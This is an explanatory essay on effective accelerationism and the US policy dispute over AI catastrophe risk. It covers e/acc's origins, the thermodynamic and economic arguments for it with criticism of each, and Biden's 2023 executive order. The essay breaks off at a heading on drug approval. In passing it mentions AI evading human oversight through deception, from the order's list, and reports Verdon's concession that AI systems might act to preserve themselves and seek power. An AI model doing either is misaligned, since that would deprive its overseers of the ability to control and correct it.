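# Effective accelerationism and the dispute over AI risk in US federal policy

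## The dispute and its terms

Effective accelerationism, usually written e/acc, is a movement that began on Twitter in 2022. Its members hold that companies should develop artificial intelligence (AI) as fast as they can, and that slowing down is itself harmful. Researchers who study existential risk argue that advanced AI could kill everyone or permanently end human control over the future. They hold that governments should act on this danger before anyone can be sure of it.

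The dispute is about what government should do. It can treat an AI catastrophe as a real possibility and require developers to report, test or wait, or it can treat slowing AI as the greater harm and remove obstacles to development. Which option looks sensible depends a good deal on how likely a catastrophe is, what the world loses by waiting, and whether a slower United States would let China take the lead.

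### The vocabulary

A *frontier model* is an AI model at or near the most capable level of its time. Because a frontier model of 2023 is ordinary by the standards of 2026, a rule that uses the term needs a test for which models count. President Joe Biden's 2023 order set its working threshold by the amount of computing used in training. President Donald Trump's Executive Order 14409, of June 2026, bases its test on performance instead. Agencies use a classified benchmarking process to decide whether a system's cyber capabilities make it a "covered frontier model", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

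*Alignment* means making an AI system pursue the goals its developers or users intend. Developers train a modern model on data and feedback rather than writing its behaviour line by line, so they have to find out afterwards what it learned, which may not be quite what they wanted. Supporting alignment work does not place a person on either side of the dispute. In *Tech Strikes Back*, published in The New Atlantis, the writer Nadia Asparouhova quotes bayeslord, one of e/acc's pseudonymous founders, complaining about tweets that say otherwise and calling "reliability engineering" valuable work. By her account, the founders object to letting fear be the main guide to innovation.

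*Superintelligence* is AI that far outperforms the best human experts at nearly every intellectual task. Nobody has built it. Many of the worst scenarios concern a poorly aligned superintelligence, though people could also do great damage by misusing a less capable system.

An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Because the loss must be permanent, a war that killed a hundred million people would not count as existential if civilisation recovered. The term also covers a future in which everyone survives but lives under AI systems that nobody can ever remove.

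*Effective altruism* (EA) is a movement that uses evidence to decide how time and money can do the most good. It grew in the 2010s through universities, philanthropy and online communities, and its early causes included malaria prevention and farm-animal welfare (Scribner, 2026, *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*). Some effective altruists are also "longtermists", who think that protecting future generations from catastrophe should be a top priority, and this led many of them to AI. EA-linked groups have funded alignment and safety research for years. One of them, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), reportedly gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017.

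EA and concern about AI catastrophe overlap, but a person can have one without the other. Scribner notes that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had deep EA ties among its early staff and funders, but that neither its chief executive, Dario Amodei, nor its president, Daniela Amodei, has identified as an effective altruist. Political opponents tend to treat the two as the same. In September 2026 the US Defense Department posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism" during a week of official attacks on people who had called for slower development.

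Accelerationists also use hostile labels. They call people who warn of catastrophe "doomers" and people who want to slow technology down "decels", short for decelerationists. Few of the people they call by these names would accept either one.

The term *accelerationist* is broader than e/acc. It applies to anyone who thinks slowing AI development is itself harmful, including investors and officials who have never used the e/acc label. So a government policy that e/acc's founders would like is, by itself, weak evidence that they influenced it.

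### Accelerationism before e/acc

The older accelerationism began in the 1990s in the philosophy department at the University of Warwick, where the British philosopher Nick Land led a group of staff and students called the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit. The group took up a suggestion by the French philosophers Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari that the radical course might be to let the market break down existing social structures even further, rather than withdraw from it. Land's group imagined capitalism continually transforming itself until machine intelligence overtook and eliminated humanity. The group had broken up by the early 2000s.

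In *The Corpse of Accelerationism*, Noys (2025), a critic of the movement, recalls coining its name more than ten years earlier. Noys defines accelerationism by its hope of using technology and abstract thought to break through to a future after capitalism. Land, in a 2017 essay that the blog Obsolete Capitalism (2017) reproduced, instead treats the destruction of capitalism and its intensification as the same process, because capitalism works by tearing itself up. On this view, the process leads only to more of itself, not to a better system.

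Two other movements use the word "accelerationism". Left-wing accelerationists, whose best-known text is a 2013 manifesto by Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams, want to use capitalism's technology to move beyond capitalism. Violent far-right accelerationists want attacks and racial conflict to bring society down. Effective accelerationists instead want the market to run faster, and their stated aim is growth.

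Noys groups e/acc with far-right accelerationism, regarding both as survivals of Land's right-wing accelerationism. He includes e/acc because it borrows Land's ideas and would free technology from regulation. E/acc does draw on Land, and a footnote in its founding document, *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, credits him with seeing capitalism as a form of intelligence. But this common origin does not mean that e/acc shares the far-right version's programme, and nothing in the *Notes* calls for violence.

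### How e/acc began

E/acc began in late-night conversations on Twitter Spaces, the site's live audio feature, according to the founders' account in diyhpl.us' *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023), a participant's transcript of a live discussion. A user called Beff Jezos, a play on the name of Amazon's founder, met bayeslord and a few others in rooms where perhaps five to twenty people would be talking at three or four in the morning. They bonded over mocking effective altruists and AI safety researchers. "EA was a popular movement, and we decided to troll them a bit," Jezos recalled. He thought a user called Zesty had come up with the movement's name, which replaces the "altruism" in "effective altruism" with acceleration.

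Behind the joke was Bayeslord's worry about a world government with universal surveillance and predictive policing. In what he admitted was a very loose paraphrase, he described a 2019 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom as recommending one. The paper, *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, discusses how a civilisation might survive technologies that make mass destruction easy. Bayeslord had also watched Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and EA's most prominent donor until his fraud conviction, gain political influence. Together, the paper and Bankman-Fried's influence made such a government seem more plausible to him.

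The name also reflected a disagreement with effective altruism about money. Effective altruists ask which gifts do the most good. In a post that Mother Jones quotes, Jezos called giving to charity "a waste" because a charity does not sustain itself and grow as a company does, and he told people to invest in inspiring startups.

In May 2022 Jezos tweeted "Introducing effective accelerationism", and a newsletter under four pseudonyms appeared that month. He later admitted that the announcement was something of a "shitpost", a deliberately unserious message. On July 10, Jezos and bayeslord (2022) published a fuller statement, *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, which derived the movement's aims from physics and evolution. Jezos was starting a company at about the same time, as he later said in AlphaGrowth's *e/acc explained by @BasedBeffJezos*.

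In the diyhpl.us transcript, bayeslord says the founders kept their statements short because they were too busy to write 50,000-word rebuttals for LessWrong, the forum where much of the early argument about AI risk took place. They then found that publishing only principles also gave critics less to attack. The brevity helped the label spread, but it also makes e/acc hard to define. Someone with "e/acc" in a Twitter name might accept the physics of the *Notes*, or might just like technology and dislike regulators.

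The label spread to well-known investors as public alarm about AI was rising. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking laboratories to stop work on systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. In May the Center for AI Safety published a statement on the "risk of extinction from AI", signed by leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind. Asparouhova, in The New Atlantis, interprets e/acc's growth largely as a reaction to such self-doubt inside the industry. She says the people it attracted include the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who published a "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" that October, and Garry Tan, president of the startup investor Y Combinator.

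Andreessen had already set himself apart from the older tradition in the 2023 audio discussion, saying that most accelerationists of left or right want to speed things up to break them, while he wanted more material progress. Tan described himself as a moderate Democrat and e/acc as nonpartisan. An informal Twitter poll of e/acc supporters divided about evenly between left and right, though such a poll shows little about supporters who did not answer. A blogger from the earlier accelerationist scene wrote in Xenogothic's *Effective Accelerationism* (2023) that Tan's remark confirmed an old suspicion that e/acc was "a centrist accelerationism", a description he did not mean as praise.

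Few people knew who Beff Jezos was until December 2023, when Forbes identified him as Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google. Forbes supported the match with a voice analysis from the National Center for Media Forensics at the University of Colorado Denver, and defended publication as in the public interest. Verdon put his real name to the account the next day. Fortune (2023) described him as the founder of Extropic, a startup then building AI hardware in secret. The movement's best-known advocate therefore had a commercial stake in the growth of AI, although that does not settle whether his arguments are right.

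### The policy in force in January 2025

The federal government already had a policy on AI risk when Forbes named Verdon. Biden had signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023, and it was the main statement of that policy when Trump returned to office in January 2025. A later Biden order, which the Federal Register (2025) printed three days before the inauguration, still cited Order 14110.

Only part of the order dealt with catastrophe. In the Federal Register's text of *Executive Order 14110* (2023), Biden set out eight principles, and several of them concern workers, civil rights, consumers, privacy and the government's own use of AI. The passages closest to the concerns of existential-risk researchers turn on a defined term, the "dual-use foundation model". This is a model with at least tens of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), which is useful across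 many contexts and performs well, or could easily be made to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order gives three examples of such tasks:

- helping non-experts to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, against a wide range of targets
- evading human control or oversight through deception or obfuscation.

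The last of these put loss of control, the central fear of existential-risk researchers, into a presidential order. A model still met the definition if its developer added safeguards to the version it gave to users.

The order directed the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from companies that were developing these models or intended to. The companies had to describe their training plans, say who held a model's weights (the parameters that anyone needs in order to run it) and how they protected them, and hand over the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws. The Secretary was to write technical criteria for which models fell under the rule. Until then the order supplied its own:

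| What had to be reported | Interim threshold |
|---|---|
| A model | more than 10^26 operations in training |
| A model trained mainly on biological sequence data | more than 10^23 operations in training |
| A computing cluster in one data centre | capacity of 10^20 operations per second for AI training, with links of over 100 gigabits per second |

An operation is a single arithmetic step, such as one multiplication. A cluster at the threshold, running at its theoretical maximum, would take about eleven and a half days to perform 10^26 operations. The limit was a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on genetic or similar biological data, so much smaller models could fall under the rule.

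The reporting rule created a duty to inform, but it gave no official the power to forbid a training run or to keep a model off the market because of bad test results. An accelerationist could still object to the paperwork and to what it might later lead to, but the order fell far short of the pause that the 2023 open letter had asked for.

The order assigned testing guidance to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department. The department set up the AI Safety Institute inside NIST to develop tests and to examine advanced models with their developers' agreement. No statute had created the institute, so the new administration needed no legislation when it renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025.

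### What an executive order can do without Congress

An executive order is a written directive from the president, mostly to federal agencies. It can have the force of law only if it draws on a power the president already has. *Executive Orders* (Richards, 2021) explains that this power must come from the Constitution or an act of Congress.

The leading case is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, from 1952. President Harry Truman had ordered the seizure of most of the country's steel mills to keep them running through a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court overturned the order. Courts still use the scheme from Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion, in which a president's power is strongest when Congress has authorised the action and weakest when the action goes against Congress's will. When Congress has been silent, the president acts in a "zone of twilight", where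 the outcome depends heavily on circumstances.

Biden based the reporting rule on the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the president direct parts of industry for national defence. Richards notes that Trump had invoked the Act in April 2020 to keep meat and poultry plants open during the pandemic. Without a statute of this kind, a president would have had little legal authority to make private companies disclose their test results.

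Congress also controls appropriations, so a president cannot use an executive order to spend more than Congress has provided, or freely attach new conditions to money it has already approved. In 2018, in *San Francisco v. Trump*, a federal appeals court ruled against an order that withheld grants from "sanctuary" cities, because Congress had not given the president that power.

The same reasoning applies to preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. In *Medellín v. Texas*, the Supreme Court refused to enforce a presidential memorandum telling state courts to honour a ruling of the International Court of Justice, because neither the Constitution nor Congress had given the president that authority. A president who opposes a state's AI law can tell federal lawyers to challenge it in court, but cannot cancel it by order alone.

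Orders are also easy to undo. They stay in force when a president leaves office, but a successor can revoke them at once without consulting anyone. The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions* (2024) follows one example through four presidents. George H. W. Bush required federal contractors to tell employees that they did not have to join a union. Bill Clinton revoked the requirement, George W. Bush restored it, and Barack Obama revoked it again. Congress can prevent this by writing an order's contents into statute, so that removing them requires a new law. It had not done so with Executive Order 14110.

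## The argument from physics and evolution

Verdon and bayeslord wrote the *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* as quick bullet points and left readers to connect them. Set out as numbered premises, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. Matter that receives a supply of energy rearranges itself to capture more of it and turn it into heat and disorder. Futures containing such matter are exponentially more probable than others.
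2. Life, intelligence and markets are all cases of this process. Organisms replicate because more replicators consume more energy, intelligence finds resources faster than evolution can, and capitalism moves resources to whichever companies and states are most useful to civilisation.
3. A population adapts faster when its members vary more.
4. Central control reduces that variety, and no controller can model a system as chaotic as a civilisation well enough to steer it.
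5. People should therefore let AI develop freely and help the process along, even if intelligence leaves its biological form.

The last line is a recommendation drawn from the claims before it about how the world works. It needs an extra assumption, that whatever the process favours is worth having. Verdon made this assumption openly in a December 2023 interview (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*). He said the adaptation that produced humanity "is good and we should keep it going" and called this e/acc's core thesis.

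### What the thermodynamics shows

Free energy is the part of a system's energy that can do useful work. Dissipating it turns it into heat and entropy, which is roughly disorder. Verdon and bayeslord take the idea of "dissipative adaptation" from the physicist Jeremy England and trace it to a result in Gavin Crooks's 1999 paper *Entropy production fluctuation theorem and the nonequilibrium work relation*.

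Suppose an experimenter pulls a folded RNA molecule open, then runs the same procedure backwards and lets it fold up. Molecules in warm water jostle about, so the work differs from one run to the next. The Crooks relation connects the two sets of runs:

P_F(W) / P_R(−W) = exp[β(W − ΔF)]

P_F(W) is the probability density for spending work W in the forward direction, and P_R(−W) is the density for getting the same work back in reverse. ΔF is the difference in free energy between the folded and unfolded states, and β is 1/(k_B T), where T is the temperature and k_B is Boltzmann's constant. If a forward run takes 5 k_B T more work than ΔF, the ratio P_F(W)/P_R(−W) is e^5, or about 148. The surplus work has become heat, and the more heat a run produces, the less often its reverse occurs.

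Experiments from RNA folding to single-electron devices have confirmed the relation, according to *Thermodynamic work in the quantum regime* (2026), and it holds however hard the experimenter drives the system. But both processes must start in thermal equilibrium, which no living thing or economy does. Averaging over the forward runs gives a companion result, the Jarzynski equality, ⟨exp(−βW)⟩ = exp(−βΔF). *Fluctuation Theorems* (2007) explains that researchers can use it to calculate an equilibrium quantity from measurements made far from equilibrium.

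The *Notes* describe the universe as "exponentially" favouring some futures, presumably referring to the exponential in this formula. But the formula compares a process with its reversal. It explains why a broken egg does not reassemble, but it does not give the probability that someone will drop the egg, or rank a future with cities above one without them.

England's own work gets closer to life. England (2012), in *Statistical Physics of Self-Replication*, a paper that a journal published the following year, used the same kind of reversibility argument to find the least heat that a self-replicator must produce. For something that copies itself at rate g and falls back into its raw materials at rate δ, the bound is:

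βΔq + Δs_int ≥ ln(g/δ)

Here Δq is the heat released for each copy and Δs_int is the change in internal entropy, in units of k_B. A replicator that copies itself once an hour and would revert once in ten billion hours must generate at least 23 units of entropy per copy, because the natural logarithm of ten billion is about 23. If its internal entropy doesn't change, it must release at least about 10^−19 joules of heat per copy at the temperature where gut bacteria grow best.

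The inequality sets the minimum energy a replicator must dissipate. *Theory of nonequilibrium free energy transduction by molecular machines* (2019) rearranges it to give a maximum growth rate, which is higher for a replicator that dissipates more and lower for one that is more durable or better organised. A replicator can also dissipate ten times the minimum and grow no faster. The inequality has no term for intelligence.

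Physicists disagree about how much we can infer even from this. Ruelle (2015), in *Biology and nonequilibrium*, rederived England's underlying relation by a different route and judged that it rested on serious physical ideas. Kolchinsky (2024), in *Thermodynamic dissipation does not bound replicator growth and decay rates*, objected to the usual reading of the bound. When a replicator copies itself, one copy plus raw material becomes two copies. The exact reverse requires two copies to meet, but ordinary decay requires only one to fall apart. Decay into waste is therefore a separate process, and no universal law ties the rates of copying and decay to the heat produced. Both physicists can be right, because Ruelle defends the general relation and Kolchinsky disputes its application to growth and decay rates.

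The opening premise has stronger support than the bound alone. The 2019 review on molecular machines describes research suggesting that driven systems tend to follow paths with higher dissipation, and so can "adapt" to the energy available even without natural selection. Verdon did not invent this idea. But the odds of reaching a given state also depend on how accessible it is and how easily the system can slip back, so high dissipation alone does not determine the outcome. Higher dissipation isn't always good for living things either. *Life efficiency does not always increase with the dissipation rate* (2017) cites models of sensory adaptation in cells, in which more dissipation would destabilise the chemical concentrations that the cell needs.

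Verdon said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that living things are far better at producing heat than a rock of similar mass. A forest fire is also better at it, turning a century of stored free energy into heat in an afternoon, and a hydrogen bomb is better than a fire. If the universe favoured whatever dissipates energy fastest, it would be hard to explain why that would lead to libraries and laboratories rather than fires and bombs.

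The step from cells to markets is even weaker. Bacteria have been dissipating energy for more than three billion years without needing brains. The comparison with natural selection has some merit, since companies compete and the ones that fail disappear. But a company often wins by doing the same work with less energy, a point that *The Beginning and the End* (2013), a study of cosmology and the meaning of life, makes about both business and evolution. None of this refutes the case for markets, since Andreessen's economic arguments, for instance, don't depend on thermodynamics.

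### Variety and Fisher's theorem

Verdon and bayeslord argue that variety is valuable by relying on what the statistician Ronald Fisher called the fundamental theorem of natural selection. In the theorem's simplest form, which applies to groups that breed true, the rise in average fitness over one generation equals the variance in fitness divided by average fitness. Fitness here means the number of surviving offspring per individual.

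Suppose half of a population has fitness 1.0 and half has fitness 1.2. The mean is 1.1, and each group is 0.1 away from it, so the variance is 0.1 squared, or 0.01. The mean should therefore rise by 0.01/1.1, or about 0.009. Counting offspring confirms this: the fitter group grows from 50% to 54.5% of the population, and the new mean is about 1.109. Greater variety speeds up selection, as fitnesses of 0.9 and 1.3 would give the same mean but four times the variance, and therefore four times the rise.

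The theorem covers only the part of the change that selection causes. If a worsening climate lowers the fitness of both groups by 0.02 each generation, the first population's average fitness falls despite adaptation, because selection adds only 0.009. Selection also uses up the variation it depends on. Without new mutations, the population moves towards a uniform fitness of 1.2 and stops there.

A population can also adapt in every generation and still die out. Start with 1,000 individuals, half with fitness 0.80 and half with 0.96:

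| Generation | Population | Mean fitness |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 0.880 |
| 10 | 386 | 0.938 |
| 50 | 65 | 0.960 |
| 100 | 8 | 0.960 |
| 200 | fewer than 1 | – |

The mean rises just as Fisher's theorem requires, but it never reaches 1, the level at which a population replaces itself.

The argument for variety assumes that failures stay local. When a startup fails, its competitors carry on and learn from it. But when an experiment could destroy everyone, each additional attempt adds to the danger. If each attempt has a 1% chance of ruin, the chance of surviving a hundred independent attempts is about 37%. Whether AI development carries this kind of risk is a question of evidence that Fisher's theorem doesn't address.

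The physicist Stephen Hsu put a version of this objection to Verdon in 2026, in Manifold's *Beff Jezos and Effective Accelerationism*. Hsu, who is sympathetic to e/acc, suggested that worried people would accept as much variety as possible if they could reduce the risk of the very worst outcomes. Verdon replied that nobody can make that trade, because breakthroughs come from the same extreme events that a cautious society would suppress. He compared acceleration to investing, where wealth compounds for people who take calculated risks but not for those who stay out of the market. But investors do make the trade he rules out. They limit how much they can lose on any one bet, because someone who stakes everything every time will eventually lose it all.

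### Chaos and central control

Much of the case against central control would hold even if the physics were wrong. In the *Notes*, Verdon and bayeslord argue that regulators see only part of what is happening, that information gets worse as it travels up a hierarchy, and that officials then act on models too simple for the system they are trying to run. In their view, total surveillance would not fix this, because any model a human can read would still be too crude. They add that officials tend to suppress variety to make their job manageable, and that whoever corrupts the top of a hierarchy gains control of everything below it.

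Verdon added an argument from chaos on the Lex Fridman Podcast. In a chaotic system, a small measurement error grows exponentially, at a rate called the Lyapunov exponent. If the error doubles every month, making measurements a thousand times more precise extends the useful forecast by only about ten months. Verdon therefore declined to give a "p(doom)", a probability that AI kills all or most people. He said such estimates reflect a human bias towards imagining frightening futures.

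But control does not always require a forecast. A thermostat keeps a house warm by reacting to the current temperature, without predicting the weather. A building code can require fire exits without anyone knowing which building will burn. Chaos is a strong objection to government plans for the course of AI over the next thirty years, but a much weaker one to a limit or a duty to report, such as the one in Biden's 2023 order.

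If civilisation is too chaotic for anyone to forecast its ruin, it is also too chaotic for optimistic forecasts. Verdon made such a forecast in the same interview, saying that, according to the laws of physics, the future will be "better and grander statistically". He defended it by saying that physics is the only prior available and that it favours growth. This defence relies on the thermodynamic argument, which has little support.

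*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) criticises e/acc from the opposite direction and treats its faith in markets as more worrying than its faith in technology. It compares the programme to running 21st-century technology with an 18th-century economic system. An institution's age is a weak argument against it, and the better objection is that markets handle a danger badly when the harm falls on people other than those who create it. In 2023 Verdon proposed liability as the remedy. He argued that if whoever deploys an AI system has to answer for what it does, customers will avoid unreliable products. Liability could work well for a faulty medical chatbot, but it cannot work for a disaster that leaves no one to sue.

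His worry about concentrated power is more persuasive, and he applies it to companies as well as governments. He pointed to OpenAI in November 2023, when a few board members came close, in his view, to destroying the organisation. He prefers open-source AI as the remedy, so that no single laboratory or state gets far ahead. Many people who fear AI catastrophe also worry about concentrated power, but they do not necessarily support his remedy.

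### The "will of the universe"

Verdon and bayeslord write that e/acc aims to follow the "will of the universe", meaning the supposed thermodynamic bias towards larger and smarter civilisations. A reader's comment under the *Notes* responds with a story about a doctor who could treat a woman's cancer but refuses because the universe wills that her nutrients return to the soil. Even if the doctor is right about the chemistry of decay, that gives the woman no reason to go without treatment.

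The philosopher David Hume argued in the 18th century that statements about what *is* the case cannot establish what *ought* to be without a premise about value. A 2026 paper, *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration*, makes the same leap from "is" to "ought" as the founders. It raises the prospect that computing will overload the biosphere, but its answer to whether growth should stop is an "unequivocal no", on the ground that scaling up is a physical imperative. "Imperative" can mean either something that must happen or something people should do, and the paper moves from one to the other without an argument.

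The chemist Wilhelm Ostwald, who won a Nobel Prize in 1909, drew a nearly opposite moral from the same physics. In 1912 he proposed a "thermodynamic imperative", which *The Beginning and the End* quotes: "Waste not free energy; treasure it and make the best use of it." The second law of thermodynamics is equally compatible with Ostwald's thrift and with e/acc's aim that civilisation should capture and use as much free energy as it can.

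One of Verdon's several replies is that thermodynamics is like gravity, in that people can disbelieve in it but cannot opt out. That is true, but if growth is inevitable, a movement to promote it is unnecessary. Verdon plainly fears that people can prevent growth, and if they can, physics has not settled the matter and they have to ask whether they want it. He does say that the bias is statistical and that civilisation's course is not fixed, which leaves room for choice but also weakens the claim that physics has already determined the outcome.

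Verdon also replies by criticising the alternative, effective altruism. He thinks effective altruists try to maximise pleasure and minimise suffering, and that this leads to absurd results, such as people wired up to feel good for ever or campaigns about shrimp farms. He acknowledged in 2026 that not all effective altruists hold that view. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, he argued that energy is an objective measure that is hard to game. But an objective measure can still measure the wrong thing. Height is objective, for example, but nobody ranks civilisations by it. Energy use is also fairly easy to game, since anyone can burn fuel for no purpose.

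Verdon's work suggests that he values something other than dissipation. His company, Extropic, is trying to build chips that use far less energy for each computation. He told Manifold that civilisation's total intelligence is its wattage multiplied by its intelligence per watt, and that this total is "the ultimate good". If he valued dissipation itself, he would have no reason to increase intelligence per watt. Intelligence is a respectable thing to value, but Verdon would have to defend that value on grounds other than the Crooks relation.

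His best reply makes the "ought" conditional. His 2026 slogan, "accelerate or die", meant that people and societies that don't adapt will lose out to those that do, so anyone who wants a place in the future should speed up. This avoids Hume's objection because it starts from something most people want. But it also depends on the prediction that going faster makes survival more likely, which existential-risk researchers deny.

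### Verdon's later version

By 2026 Verdon was putting less weight on entropy and more on persistence, a system's ability to keep itself going. He told Manifold that living systems get smarter so that they can predict their surroundings and avoid fatal surprises. On this account, pleasure and pain are only rough signals of whether an organism is likely to survive. He wanted to maximise how long civilisation lasts. He said he was preparing papers with followers of the neuroscientist Karl Friston.

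The term "free energy" has two meanings here. In Friston's theory, it is a statistical quantity that measures how badly an organism's model fits what it senses, and organisms act to reduce it. Verdon wants civilisation to capture free energy in the ordinary thermodynamic sense. He believes the two are linked, but the shared name is not evidence that they are.

Persistence is a better goal than dissipation. It rules out the hydrogen bomb, which dissipates a lot of energy but does not last. It also brings e/acc closer to its opponents, since anyone who wants civilisation to last as long as possible has good reason to care about extinction. The remaining disagreement is mostly factual. Verdon thinks a stagnant civilisation will eventually face an asteroid it cannot stop or a political system it cannot escape, and he most fears a world government that controls the only powerful AI.

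He also told Manifold that his views on centralisation had "evolved". He used to want none, but now thought a little was useful if it was simple, such as the Federal Reserve setting a single interest rate. He thought some AI regulation might be acceptable in principle, but he had seen no proposal of the right scope, and until people understood the technology better he thought "no regulation is best". This is much milder than the language of the 2022 document, which dismissed top-down control as practically impossible.

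Some of the earlier extreme statements were deliberate. Verdon said he had created Beff Jezos as an "instrumental character" who would take the position furthest from prevailing opinion, because social media rewards extremes and he wanted to pull the debate in that direction. Reason's *Guillaume Verdon* (2024) quotes what is probably the best-known example, a line aimed at developers who model AI on people: "We're building the conduit for the thermodynamic god that created us." It is hard to know how literally to take this line, and the founders seem to have liked the ambiguity.

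In April 2026 Verdon debated Vitalik Buterin, the founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, in a16z's *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* (2026). Buterin's alternative to e/acc, defensive acceleration or d/acc, would speed up protective technologies rather than dangerous ones. Verdon had earlier called it a fork of e/acc that sought a middle ground with AI safety. The debate was partly about whether anyone can or should steer AI progress.

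Verdon's argument that fear of AI catastrophe is "hyperstitious" hardly changed between 2023 and 2026. He holds that believing in a catastrophe makes it more likely, because people steer towards what they imagine. He may be partly right, since laboratories that study dangerous abilities do sometimes create them. But warnings also prevent disasters, as they did with the ozone layer.

### Minds after humans

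The *Notes* say e/acc has "no particular allegiance" to biology. Verdon and bayeslord expect intelligence to need a non-biological form to spread to the stars, and they compare attachment to the human form with the old belief that the Sun goes round the Earth. They add that humans would never have existed if every species in our ancestry had feared its successors. That is true, but it gives humans a reason to be glad, not their ancestors, and most branches of the evolutionary tree died out.

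Verdon usually describes a gentler outcome than AI replacing humans. In 2023 he thought the most likely future was that people would augment themselves with AI and live alongside purely artificial minds. In 2026 he told Manifold that humans who stayed as they are would gradually die out, while others would alter their genes, merge with machines or give way to wholly synthetic beings. He expected all of these to happen and said he was at peace with it.

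On his podcast, Lex Fridman raised AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks's argument that natural selection will favour AI systems over people and could end in human extinction. Verdon answered that markets do the selecting, and that they keep the systems people find useful, much as people turned wolves into dogs. The comparison holds only while people control the selection. It is also hard to reconcile with Verdon's later view that every lasting system acts to preserve itself. He conceded in 2026 that AI systems might come to act to preserve themselves if they were no longer shut down after each task, and he advised people not to threaten them. Verdon's theory therefore gives some reason to expect capable AI to seek power, though that question extends beyond his theory.

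Another fear is that the successors might not be conscious. To many people, a universe full of brilliant machines with no inner experience would be empty. Verdon and bayeslord dismiss this worry in a single bullet point, claiming that such "zombie" intelligences will be at an evolutionary disadvantage against conscious ones. They give no evidence for this, and it fits poorly with their suggestion that consciousness arises naturally once intelligence is great enough, because then there would be no highly intelligent zombies for conscious machines to compete with.

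If it does not, it is unclear why selection would favour conscious minds. Natural selection and markets act on what a system does, so an unconscious system that behaved exactly like a conscious being would find the same resources and win the same customers. For conscious minds to win, consciousness would have to make possible some useful behaviour that an unconscious system could not match, or could match only by using more resources. That might be true, but nobody has identified such a behaviour, and unconscious things such as viruses compete very successfully.

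Verdon has spoken warmly of "the preciousness of consciousness in our universe", but under his proposed measure of progress, a civilisation of conscious beings would score the same as a civilisation of beings without consciousness if both captured the same amount of energy for the same length of time.

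## The case that regulation and delay do harm

The accelerationist case can be made without thermodynamics. Marc Andreessen's *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) puts Beff Jezos and bayeslord at the top of a list of "patron saints", but its arguments are economic and political. Andreessen co-founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), which invests in OpenAI and AI startups, and the firm's policy staff have since turned his arguments into proposals for legislators. They argue that people die waiting for what AI could provide, that rules written in fear protect large companies, that licensing gives too much power to officials and a few firms, and that people find a technology's faults by using it.

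### Deaths from delay

In *Why AI Will Save the World*, Andreessen (2023) credits human intelligence with nearly every gain in living standards and expects AI to multiply it. He predicts a patient tutor for every child, an assistant for every scientist and many more new medicines. If he is right, each year of delay harms people whom AI would have helped. In the manifesto, four months later, he wrote that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and that preventing AI from saving people is "a form of murder".

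The word "murder" is stronger than the argument needs, since an official who delays a new product is usually trying to prevent deaths. The official can still be wrong on balance, and there is good reason to expect officials to err toward too much delay. When a bad product kills people, their families know whom to blame, but people who die because a good product arrived late seldom know that it could have saved them. Even honest and competent officials therefore face more pressure to avoid approving a bad product than to avoid delaying a good one.

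Andreessen also argues that delay hurts the public as well as investors. He cites the economist William Nordhaus, who found that innovators keep only about 2% of the value their technology creates. At that rate, blocking a product that would create $100 billion in value would cost its makers $2 billion and everyone else $98 billion. But the 2% figure is an average for past technologies, and it does not subtract the harm they did to bystanders.

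The argument that delaying AI will cost lives still rests mostly on forecasts. In August 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said the most accurate criticism of AI companies was that they had not yet delivered on their big promises to benefit the world (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*). Accelerationists therefore rely on evidence from two older technologies, nuclear power and medicines, where researchers have tried to count the people harmed by caution.

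### Nuclear power

Andreessen calls the failure to deploy civilian nuclear power on a large scale "perhaps the most catastrophic mistake in Western society in my lifetime". He blames the precautionary principle, the idea that governments should act against a serious danger before it is fully proven, and says its inventors wanted to stop nuclear power. Historians more often trace the principle to West German policy on air pollution in the early 1970s. His argument depends more on the principle's effect than on its origin. He believes it led to fewer reactors and therefore more smoke from coal.

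He does not estimate deaths, but others have. Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen (2013), in *Prevented Mortality and Greenhouse Gas Emissions from Historical and Projected Nuclear Power*, estimated that nuclear plants had prevented about 1.84 million deaths from air pollution between 1971 and 2009. They multiplied the electricity that reactors had produced by the number of deaths that coal and gas cause per unit of electricity. Peter Lang (2017), in *Nuclear Power Learning and Deployment Rates*, considered plants that were never built. He calculated that nuclear power could have prevented up to 9.5 million deaths by 2015 if costs had kept falling and construction had kept growing as they did before the 1970s.

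Benjamin Sovacool and colleagues objected that the 2013 estimate compared nuclear power only with fossil fuels and ignored renewables and energy efficiency. Lang's estimate is weaker because it extends an early trend for some four decades, and few industries sustain their early growth for that long. Regulation was also only one cause of the slowdown. American utilities cancelled reactors in the 1970s partly because demand for electricity was growing more slowly and borrowing had become expensive. France built most of its reactors in about fifteen years through a state monopoly, which counts against the manifesto's claim that centralised planning is "doomed to fail".

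Even so, a tenth of Lang's upper estimate would be nearly a million deaths, far more than reactor accidents have caused. Caution about a frightening technology can cause deaths by keeping a familiar one in use. This reasoning is harder to apply to AI because nobody can yet measure how many people die each year for lack of a better AI system, as epidemiologists can measure deaths per unit of coal power.

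### Drug approval

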